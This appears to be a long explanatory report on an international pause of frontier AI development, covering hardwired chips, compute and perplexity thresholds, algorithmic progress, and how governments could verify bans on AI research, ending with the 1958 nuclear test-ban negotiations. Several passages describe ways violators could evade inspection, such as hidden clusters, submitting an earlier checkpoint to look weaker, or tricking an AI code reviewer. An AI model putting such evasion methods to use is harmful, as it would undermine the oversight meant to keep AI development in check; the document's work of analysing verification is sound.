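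The most extreme version builds one model permanently into the chip. A start-up called Taalas already sells a chip that holds an eight-billion-weight model from Meta. It claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that no independent tests have appeared. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips. Such chips are a poor investment while companies replace their models every few months, but they would make more sense during a pause.

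People could keep using AI, so this would cost the economy much less than closing data centres would. The losses would fall on owners of existing chips, which governments would phase out as the new ones arrived, and on anyone who would have benefited from better models. Fithian, Holliday and an economist colleague suggest in Mint that scientists could keep some training chips at internationally governed sites for declared research. They also warn that, without regulation, the companies whose models went into the chips could become monopolists.

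The new chips would take time to design and produce. Until they are ready, inspectors would have to restrict the old ones to inference, using verification tools that Fithian says are still under development. He thinks imperfect tools may be enough because cheating would have to happen on such a large scale. By his estimate, training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

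The proposal deals with much of Forethought's worry about stored chips, since a country that broke the agreement would first have to make new training chips. Its factories could probably switch back to making them, but advanced chips take months to manufacture, so other countries would have months of warning instead of hours. People and approved models could still look for better training methods, so know-how could keep accumulating. The Taalas chip also accepts small sets of extra weights that adjust how the built-in model behaves. Someone could train these on a small hidden cluster and load them onto the chip, so hardwiring does not rule out every form of post-training.

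Hidden chips remain a weakness. The paper acknowledges that the pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips, and that cheating becomes easier as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a model that took 100,000 chips at the start of the pause would take about 400 after five years. The safeguards could therefore fail before a ten-year pause ended unless governments also slowed research on algorithms.

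## Where to draw the line, and how fast it goes out of date

Inspectors can't enforce a ban on "dangerous AI" unless the ban defines it by something they can measure. Governments care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists, and by then it may be too dangerous to contain. Most proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which governments would forbid a run or require permission.

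MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why computation is a useful substitute for capability. More computation generally produces a more capable model. Developers can calculate a run's total before they start, so they are unlikely to cross the line by accident. Outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips, and the total also tracks the run's cost. But better data or algorithms can make a small run produce a stronger model than a large one. The parties also need rules for counting operations, because developers can train on shorter, less precise numbers, which chips process faster. The draft treaty would count every operation in whatever format the developer used.

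### The published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify a threshold. Besides MIRI's draft treaty, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The table converts their limits on cluster speed into numbers of H100s, assuming 10^15 operations per second for each.

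| Proposal | Forbids training runs above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Forbids clusters above | Requires a licence or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | No fixed limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
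| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

Companies could repeat today's largest training runs under licence if the limit were 10^27 FLOP, but not if it were 10^25. MIRI's limit is lower than the computation used to train some models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Training gpt-oss-20b took about a ninth as much as gpt-oss-120B, so a developer could still train a comparable model with approval. A run at MIRI's limit costs around a million dollars, which many universities and start-ups could afford.

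Existing laws are much looser. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, President Biden's 2023 executive order contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on makers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Why MIRI's line is so low

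Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Companies use scaling laws to estimate from small experiments how accurately a larger model will predict text, but these laws do not show which abilities the model will have, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore calls its limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. Because nobody would monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP, MIRI is also betting that secretly invented methods could not build it with less than that.

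MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right choice is to brake. It says current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. Companies say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI also expects a treaty to take one or two years to take effect, by which time 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model than it does now.

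MIRI accepts that setting the limit too low would give up much value. The draft treaty reduces the loss by letting people keep using existing models and by inviting exceptions for narrow uses. A low limit is also harder to enforce because inspectors struggle to find small sites, but MIRI gave this little weight. Someone who mainly fears secret projects might prefer a higher limit that inspectors can reliably enforce, while someone who mainly fears a sudden improvement in methods has reason to accept a lower limit and more undetected cheating.

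### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second when it works with 8-bit numbers. If the chips are busy half the time, 16 of them together perform 16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would therefore need:

- 625,000 seconds, or about a week, to reach 10^22 FLOP;
- about 72 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit for post-training;
- about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

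MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters this small, but it thinks a two-year run would be longer than any so far and might be detected. The limit on post-training is weaker, because an owner who ignored the approval rule could take an existing model and use up the whole post-training allowance in ten weeks. Aguirre's proposal leaves larger gaps, since 1,000 H100s, also busy half the time, could reach his licensing limit of 10^25 FLOP in about four months.

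Better methods would shorten all these times. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln(100)/ln(r) years to fall a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. The table gives this time for three estimates of r.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 does today | Time 16 H100s would need, one year from now, to match a two-year run today |
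|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8 months |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 6 weeks |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 12 days |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100 times as much compute as MIRI's strict limit allows. If training methods kept getting three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model of that size within the limit after 4.2 years. If they became 60 times as efficient each year, it would take 13 months, less time than MIRI expects the treaty might need to come into effect.

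### How fast methods improve

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on pre-training, the main stage of training on a large body of text, between 2012 and 2023. Progress was uneven, and they estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two ordinary years of progress. Scher and colleagues worry about such leaps because they could come with little warning.

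The higher figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models released between 2023 and 2025 and includes post-training. For a given level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The slope implies that the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This measures catch-up, or how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls, rather than how quickly new methods push the best models further.

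In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one participant objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and that test questions leak into the training data, either of which would make later models look more capable than they are. More of the later models have also learnt to reason at length before answering, so they may save computation in training by using more of it on each answer. The reply was that reasoning is a genuine improvement in method, as the transformer was, although the trade-off might make some comparisons unfair. Critics also suspected that inefficient early models such as xAI's Grok exaggerated the fall in training computation. At three levels of capability that included no such models, the slopes still implied 16- to 26-fold falls each year, which one critic found reasonable or slightly high.

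Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, disputed the method but agreed that threefold was much too low for catch-up progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. If the yearly fall is tenfold, a fixed line would become a hundred times looser in two years.

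Companies achieved these gains while running increasingly large experiments, so the rate might drop during a halt. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago review that found the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and test. Epoch also thinks that better data may account for most of the improvement. If so, a treaty that restricted only new algorithms would not restrict the main cause of progress, though MIRI's draft also covers the selection and generation of training data.

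### Post-training and longer thinking

A limit on pre-training would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own measure, GPT-5.2's pre-training was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He attributes nearly all the progress since GPT-4 to post-training and reasoning. This is why MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit on post-training, ten times lower than the limit for new models. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts towards the post-training limit.

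A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by running it for longer on each question, which uses more computation for inference but none for training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that rapid growth in inference could undermine rules based on training computation. *The Inference Gap* describes how a developer could train a model below the threshold and then use enough inference computation to get frontier-level performance without meeting the stricter rules.

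During his fellowship with MIRI's governance team, Ruiloba Portilla tested how far extra inference can make up for less training compute (*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, 2026). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 reached with 111,000. He estimates that models generally need about 25 times more inference to make up for ten times less training, although the token counts on this test differ by only about 14 times. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times.

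Longer thinking is only a partial substitute for training. Scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each additional token as gpt-oss-20b did, but on some easier tests the smaller model gained more. So a model trained with 10^24 FLOP probably can't make up for a hundredfold difference in training by thinking for longer, especially on hard problems.

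But inference is quickly becoming cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests falls by a factor of about 73 a year, or 27 if an outlier is left out. At either rate, a 25-fold increase in inference would cost no more after a year than the original amount does today. Cheap inference also lets a developer have one model think at length about many problems and then train another model of similar size on its best answers. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence of companies doing this repeatedly, but thinks they have what they need to do so. MIRI's treaty counts computation that updates a model's weights, and its definition of a training run does not mention inference used to write the training data.

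### Capability levels

AI companies draw their own lines in their safety frameworks. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, defines a capability threshold as a specific ability that might make a model an unacceptable risk unless its maker took precautions. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking is an example. The Forum says thresholds could in principle be based on the probability and severity of harm instead, but researchers have no historical data for estimating either.

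A capability line measures what governments care about, and it does not go out of date when methods improve. But evaluators check it by testing the finished model, after the training that a halt is meant to prevent, and failing to elicit a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the ability is absent. A company also usually sets its own levels, judges whether a model has reached them, and may respond with safeguards instead of a stop, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports the views of 166 experts, found it still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

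### Automated research and self-improvement

A threshold for automated AI research would apply when AI systems did a certain share of the work of building their successors, or sped up progress by a certain amount. MIRI considers the ability to automate AI research particularly important because restrictions on research would be harder to verify if many people had systems that could do it.

Measuring a company's rate of progress requires access to its records, staff and test results, and even then the answer can be uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so METR could not have said whether the company had broken a rule against progress at more than twice the old rate. Evaluators also need months of results to estimate the rate, so they would detect a violation late.

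A complete ban on AI helping to build AI would come too late, because OpenAI's latest models have already had "meaningful design input from AI", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A ban on recursive self-improvement therefore has to specify how much help is too much. Narayanan's version of the ban would apply when no people were involved, but a company could get around it by having someone approve decisions they did not understand. Inspectors would have to judge whether the people in charge could really have refused.

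Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop its successor is easier to check. Inspectors could compare the date training ended with the date staff or AI agents first used the model for research. The rule would allow at most four to six generations a year, but it would not limit how much each generation improved on the last. A company could also avoid some of the delay by using an almost finished version of the model.

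### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a line based on how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pre-training, and that post-training and prompting mainly draw it out.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. A model reads text it has not trained on and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its score is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

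OpenAI measures this on a fixed collection of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table's third column converts each score into the average (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token.

| Model before post-training | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What developers report |
|---|---|---|---|
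| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% | Roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol's base model |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Expected in future | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity score they won't go below until they can monitor AI behaviour better, for example with a successor to today's checks on models' written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the monitoring milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

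Unlike a FLOP limit, a perplexity limit accounts for better algorithms and cleaner data, because perplexity falls when they produce a stronger base model from the same computation. It is also more practical than a capability test, because developers can track perplexity during training and stop when they reach the limit. Scaling laws predict perplexity, so a developer using familiar methods can estimate the final score before starting.

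Pachocki acknowledges four of the proposal's weaknesses, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Companies use different test data. The score does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It ignores reasoning and other gains after pre-training. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. As models get closer to that score, small improvements will represent larger jumps in intelligence, so a limit would have to become more precise when it matters most.

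A better score also doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a model becomes more confident, its score improves only if it also becomes sufficiently more accurate. As an invented example, a model that gives the correct token a 90% chance three times out of four and a 1% chance otherwise scores 1.23, where lower is better. A less confident model that always gives the correct token a 45% chance scores 0.80, even if its first guess is wrong more often. A perplexity limit could therefore stop the less accurate model and allow the more accurate one.

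The published scores also need checking. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord, who has written on how longer thinking affects AI governance, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly due to how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data. OpenAI's scores can be compared directly with Microsoft's only because Microsoft used the same test data and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests counting the bits a model needs to predict each byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

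Inspectors would also have to prevent a company from making its model look weaker than it is. A company could submit an earlier checkpoint, or train on less code so that the model did worse on a test made of code. Inspectors could use secret data from many fields to test the weights the company actually uses. They still could not detect a stronger, undeclared model this way, so they would also need to keep track of the chips.

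Governments could also use perplexity to update a limit on training FLOP. Each year, they could train small models with the latest methods and compare their perplexity with that of older models trained with the same amount of computation. The size of the improvement would indicate how far to lower the limit. Governments would need another measure for gains from post-training, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity.

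## Can limits on AI research be checked?

Governments could lower a compute limit each year as training methods improve, but the limit would eventually apply to clusters too small for inspectors to find. MIRI's governance team therefore also wants to stop some of the research that improves these methods. Scher and colleagues argue that their draft treaty would fail without this restriction.

The first is steady progress. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, inspectors have to watch clusters a third the size each year. To keep the same margin of safety, governments would have to lower the treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, even one H100 would exceed the limit.

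Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues put the saving from the transformer at sevenfold, a figure they take from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), but the jump may have been larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give that paper's figure as 60, and they estimate the saving at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs. At a threefold improvement each year, a factor of 77 is about four years of progress. If governments reviewed the limit once a year, a jump of that size could happen between two reviews.

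Finally, someone might build general AI without deep learning, the training of large neural networks that produces today's frontier models. Another approach might need so little computation that a compute limit would never apply to it. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. This doesn't show that anyone is close to finding one. A ban on looking for them would also be the hardest to enforce, since the work might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

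### What the draft treaty would forbid

The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Controlled research could continue under monitoring, but countries could not fund, host or supervise prohibited research, or supply chips for it. Each country would have an agency to punish violations and advise researchers whose work came close to the limits. Anyone who accidentally found a prohibited result could report it to the agency through a secure channel.

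Permitted and restricted research would be hard to separate. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up part of a transformer's calculation without changing the result, so it helps a team training a medical model as much as a team training a general one. Officials would have to judge a method by what other people might later do with it. Alignment research that produces new training methods raises the same problem.

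The treaty's list of approved methods would be easier to enforce. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A researcher who secretly found a better method would have to reveal it to use it in a monitored data centre, but the list would offer no protection against its use in an undeclared one.

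The treaty would also rely on monitoring the people who can do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical to frontier development. They estimate thousands or tens of thousands when they include others with the necessary skills. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and a researcher's own country could send someone to attend. The officials would also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. Governments might pay researchers to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

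These checks would work best on people who were already prominent when the treaty began. They would work less well on talented students who entered the field later, so governments would have to keep updating the list of people to watch.

### How much computing new methods need

If researchers needed a large cluster to discover a better method, inspectors could stop them by controlling chips, and governments would have less reason to watch people. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much computation the experiments in each original paper used and how fast the hardware was. About half of the innovations could have been developed on hardware no faster than eight H100s, and the draft treaty would leave twice that much unmonitored.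 Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount of computation.

The transformer was one of the AI advances that took little compute to develop. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, and Barnett estimates that all the experiments in their paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, busy half the time, could do that much computation in about 42 minutes.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully than the researchers he studied did. He also left out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. He counted every innovation as equally valuable, though a few probably produced most of the gains.

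Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and measured how much computation each needed to predict text equally well. The transformer needed about 8 times less at a low standard of accuracy and 29 times less at a higher one. Most of the other improvements they tested helped by about the same factor at every scale, and by less than tenfold in total. Extrapolating to the size of 2023's training runs, they concluded that the transformer and a better way of dividing computation between model size and training text account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale). They infer that limits on computing could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, because researchers with few chips may not notice that an idea works.

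Sanderson, Foley and colleagues draw a less reassuring conclusion from similar experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They found that some algorithmic improvements hurt small models and began to help only as the models grew, but others together made small models up to 3.5 times as efficient. They argue that hardware controls would slow progress without stopping it, and that governments also need some way to follow and perhaps guide research on algorithms.

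The two papers agree that the largest gains tend to appear at larger scales, but these scales are still small by the treaty's standards. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a typical notable training run in 2023 used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in a little over nine days. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore test ideas at a scale where the transformer's advantage was already very large, although a serious research programme would need many such runs. The treaty would be better at stopping discoveries whose value is apparent only in frontier-sized runs. These may become more common, since the computation used to develop new methods has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median for a new method will reach 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's limit for a single training run, by 2028. But some of the growth may have come from companies having more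 chips available, even if their researchers didn't need that much computation.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Chip controls would thus leave a good deal of research possible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how governments could detect it. Scher takes no position on exactly which research they should ban. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known AI company, and academics or small groups acting alone. He lists 28 methods, grouped by target and ordered by priority within each group.

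| Target | Methods, starting with the highest priority |
|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk people and organisations; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; leaders stressing compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared organisations | Review of code by AI; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; compliance statements signed by several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; records on request; tests for unexplained gains in models; controlled workplaces |
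| Declared chips | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of inference for forbidden research; review of training data; classification of chip activity; allowing only approved models |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | Not developing AI that can do AI research; keeping such AI from spreading; protecting secret methods and data |

Scher gives no probability that any of these 28 would work. He ordered them by his informal judgement of costs and benefits, and he is uncertain how easy verification would be overall. He says five of them, including training for researchers, are not verification in the usual sense.

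He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help most in finding secret projects, and governments could start using both quickly. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international judge might need to issue search warrants, so that governments could not protect their own projects. The chemical weapons treaty lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere, with no right of refusal, but no country has used that power.

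Scher prefers automated checks for declared organisations. An AI system could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research, so the company would not have to show them its secrets. But inspectors would have to make sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A signed statement from five employees would take little effort to collect, but a competent violator could easily arrange one. Tests of finished models could reveal an unexplained improvement if inspectors had access to the models, but that would only be a reason to investigate.

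Lie detection shows how these methods could harm innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 10,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and that a test catches eight of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others, or about 500 innocent people. Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but thinks that even weak signals could prompt a closer look. In this example, officials would look more closely at about 60 innocent people for each violator they found.

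A ban could achieve a lot without catching everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls a hundredfold in about four years. With a tenth of the effort, that fall would take about 42 years if progress slowed in proportion, or about 13 if progress slowed only to a third of its former rate. Either delay would help a halt last, but Scher's estimate is least reliable for a secret state project, which criminal penalties would not deter.

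### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and whistleblowers help only while research needs people. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. In an Anthropic experiment, automated alignment researchers have already invented and tested training methods. A secret project that once needed twenty specialists might then need three people to look after the machines. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that nobody reported it would rise from 82% to 97%.

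Scher concludes that once AI systems are good enough, a secret project needs only computing power. Inspectors would have to find nearly every relevant cluster, because running a capable model takes relatively few chips and some smaller models run on consumer hardware. Yet investigators might fail to trace about a million of the chips already sold.

Inspectors could have software in declared data centres scan the questions that people and AI agents send to a model, and its answers, for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses. Proving to a rival government that the scan covered everything would be much harder, and users might disguise their requests. Scher thinks people would object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of researchers. That seems right for an AI agent working alone, but the software would also read what customers write.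 He would let human reviewers see conversations only if the software raised an alarm.

Governments could instead allow chips to run only approved models. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor record. Governments could also prevent developers from building models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. Checking the data would require methods that aren't ready, and a low score would not prove that the model lacked the ability. These rules would also come too late for capable models that already exist, which the draft treaty would let people keep using.

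### Freedom of inquiry and nuclear secrecy

Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression, excessive surveillance, or suppression of legitimate research. They could also leak secrets, and well-meaning officials might damage research that the treaty allows. He also acknowledges that a catalogue of checks could help people evade them, though he thinks his paper adds little to that risk.

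Even a government that never abused its powers would restrict what people may study and tell one another. Scientists usually find errors by publishing their work and letting others criticise it, and some of the forbidden work might have shown that a danger was smaller than officials believed. The draft treaty gives the head of its technical body emergency powers that would also cover the boundaries of forbidden research, so a scientist could start a project legally and find it banned the next day. Cautious researchers would probably avoid permitted work near those boundaries too. The United States and China could each veto a later proposal to loosen the rules, which would give the Chinese government a say in what American universities may study.

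A ban on AI research might not survive in US courts. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect the constitutional protection of free speech to cover academic AI research and probably, to a lesser degree, commercial research. A rule against publishing research would be a prior restraint, which means the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such a rule is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government would struggle to prove this about a paper on training methods if the danger depended on several further discoveries. Limits on chips avoid this problem because hardware isn't speech.

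Defenders of research restrictions often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Mark and Scher also point out that physicists started the secrecy themselves. In 1940, Leo Szilard and his colleagues began withholding results that might help Germany build a bomb. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

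This shows that withholding a single result can matter, but it worked partly because the Germans made a mistake. The basic science was already public, and a country that wanted a bomb still had to build enormous factories. Mark and Scher acknowledge that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to the small number of nuclear states. Restrictions on AI research would have to work without such a physical obstacle, because they are meant to stop discoveries that would make large clusters unnecessary. Nuclear secrecy also kept knowledge from rivals while government laboratories continued the research, whereas the treaty would require governments to stop the research themselves.

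American courts have also not settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Scher and colleagues also mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. This is a better model for anyone worried about freedom of inquiry, because the scientists helped write the rules and specified which experiments were off limits. AI researchers could draw up a similar list, but it could not include methods nobody had thought of yet.

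## What the nuclear test ban shows about verification research

People who want governments to fund verification research often cite nuclear arms control. According to the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, rivals could agree on nuclear limits largely because engineers built the tools to check them. The history of the nuclear test ban is a useful check on that claim. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain failed to ban all tests, partly because they disagreed about how well anyone could detect small underground explosions. The American government paid for a large research programme on the problem, and seismologists had largely solved it by the late 1960s, but a ban on all tests has still not come into force.

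### The Geneva conference of 1958

Weapons designers explode test bombs to find out whether a new design works, so a ban on tests would have slowed the arms race. In the 1950s they exploded most of them in the open air, and radioactive fallout turned many people against testing. In 1954 fallout from an American test killed a Japanese fisherman. Other countries could easily detect open-air tests from their sound, radio waves and debris. But in September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton bomb called Rainier, with the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT, deep in the rock of its Nevada test site, and no radioactive material escaped. The only early sign of such a test at a distance is its seismic waves, the vibrations it sends through the earth.

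On 1 July 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts, to work out how to police a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT). Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the delegates had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. They also accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake, which was to check whether the first P-wave moved the ground up or down. P-waves travel through the earth much as sound travels through air, and reach a distant station before other seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground at some stations should first move down.

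The smaller the explosions a network had to identify, the more stations it needed:

| Network | Size | What its backers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stations (Western estimate) | No new stations | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 20 kilotons or more, but only 5% from 1 kiloton up |
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 control posts | Existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests |
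| British proposal | 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismic stations, and ten ships | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |
| American study | About 650 stations | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |

The delegates recommended a network based on the British proposal. At 5 kilotons it would leave a tenth of events unexplained. The Soviets estimated that this would be 20 events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. The Western delegates wanted inspectors to visit the site of every unexplained event. The Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

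The two governments also disagreed about the purpose of the meeting. The Soviet government expected a treaty to follow and sent a senior diplomat with its scientists. The American government wanted to know whether a treaty was feasible, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

### New data and the big hole

In October 1958 the United States conducted the Hardtack II nuclear tests. Only two of the eight underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave seismologists enough data to judge the proposed network. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts at Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the earlier Rainier test. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviets that the network would reliably identify only explosions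 above about 20 kilotons, instead of 5.

Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes happen and how large an explosion has to be to produce a given magnitude, and he had underestimated the network's ability to detect small events. All three errors made a ban look harder to police than it was. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* acknowledged in 1959 that its estimates suffered from "all the limitations of that small sample".

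Soviet scientists first rejected the data because the Americans had not used the instruments specified at Geneva. Their more serious objection was that the Americans had included in their averages readings taken between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the explosions, where seismic waves are weak because a layer of the earth's mantle scatters them. Including these readings made the two explosions look smaller than they were.

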